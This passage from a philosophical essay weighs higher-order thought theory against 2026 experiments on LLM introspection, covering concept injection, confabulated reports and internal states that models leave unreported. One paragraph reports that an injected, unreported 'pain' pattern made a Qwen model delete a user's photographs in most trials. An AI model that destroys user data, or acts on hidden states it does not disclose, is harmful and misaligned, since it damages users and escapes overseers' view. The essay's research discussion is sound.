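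A higher-order thought has to specify which state the person is in, so a thought that something odd is going on would not make anyone conscious of seeing red, even on the nonrelational reading. Some concepts are also much easier to detect than others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 detected 242 of 500 concepts on at least 32 percent of trials and the rest less often.

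Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen about experiences it could not have had. They injected only concepts of ordinary nouns, but told Qwen that they could switch on visual imagery or the sensation of having hands. They then asked whether it was seeing images or could feel its hands. With one setting, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it could feel its hands.

If a suitable higher-order thought lay behind those answers, Berger and Brown's reading would imply that Qwen had experiences as of having hands. But with the same setting, Qwen also said 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, so some of its claims about hands probably came only from a readiness to say yes to strange questions. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, which is some evidence that those reports did not come from this readiness alone.

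Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even accurate reports of injections require thoughts about internal states. A simple rule could trigger the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever activity rose above some threshold. The sentence would usually be true, although nothing in the system would represent its states as states. To test what models were responding to, the researchers left the activity unchanged on some trials and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain subject. Two models that had done well on Lindsey's task often reported these trials as injections too. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they could not reliably distinguish prompt manipulations from injections.

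This failure does not refute higher-order thought theory. People can be aware of a pain without knowing what caused it, and Singh and colleagues say that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. Their threshold example is more worrying for the theory, because it shows how little a correct report may involve.

Models can sometimes report where a change occurred as well as that one occurred. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three models which position it was. The models' average accuracy was between 44 and 66 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They also found small groups of components that influenced whether a model reported a change, and others that influenced which position it named, so the process is more complicated than a single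 threshold.

But the location of a change may be very easy to recover. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's activity which of nine sentences they had altered. On an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. A trained model's own answers were right 90 percent of the time when the researchers made the change at the first layer, but only 38 percent when they made it a few layers later. Success on such a task therefore need not reflect a general ability to inspect internal states.

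### States that models do not report

A model might also have thoughts about its own states that never reach its output. Rosenthal holds that most higher-order thoughts are unconscious, so the lack of a report does not show the lack of a thought. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity showed signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

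In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a pattern of activity to another Qwen model during neutral tasks, then asked the model what had changed. The pattern distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of similar states, such as sadness. The model never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet a simple classifier could distinguish the pain pattern from the sadness pattern almost perfectly at the point where the model began its report.

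The pattern also affected the model's behavior. When the model could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80 percent of trials with the pain pattern and at most 29 percent with the sadness pattern. Whether or not this state has anything to do with pain, it resembles the nonconscious states in Rosenthal's theory because it influences behavior without the model reporting it.

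Ferrara found that two smaller models learned, with training, to name the injected state correctly every time. But a trained report may not depend on the state itself. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training led models to rely on signals that merely accompany the state. Changing the state during training and teaching the model to report the changed value worked better.

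Even a text-only model that reported its states perfectly would have no reason to say that it sees red. If someone injected the concept of red, the model would accurately report that it was thinking about red. To find an empty thought of seeing red, researchers would have to look for a state that occurs when the model represents itself, but not a character in a story, as seeing red. This state should also affect more than one sentence. For example, the model might start to answer questions about what is in front of it instead of replying that it cannot see. None of these experiments looked for such a state.

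### Verdicts on the two cases

The verdicts below are about whether a thought of seeing red would give the thinker an experience as of seeing red. They assume that the blind speaker really asserts the thought and does not seem to infer it, as in the case of the fever.

| Reading of the theory | Are borrowed concepts sufficient? | Blind speaker | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonrelational | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can have such a thought about itself, which no experiment has shown |
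| Nonrelational | No | No, though he might have a vague sense of seeing something | No, even if it has some thoughts about its own states |
| Relational | Yes | No, because he has no visual state of red | No, because it has no visual state of red |
| Relational | No | No, because he lacks both the visual state and a suitable concept | No, because it lacks both the visual state and a suitable concept |
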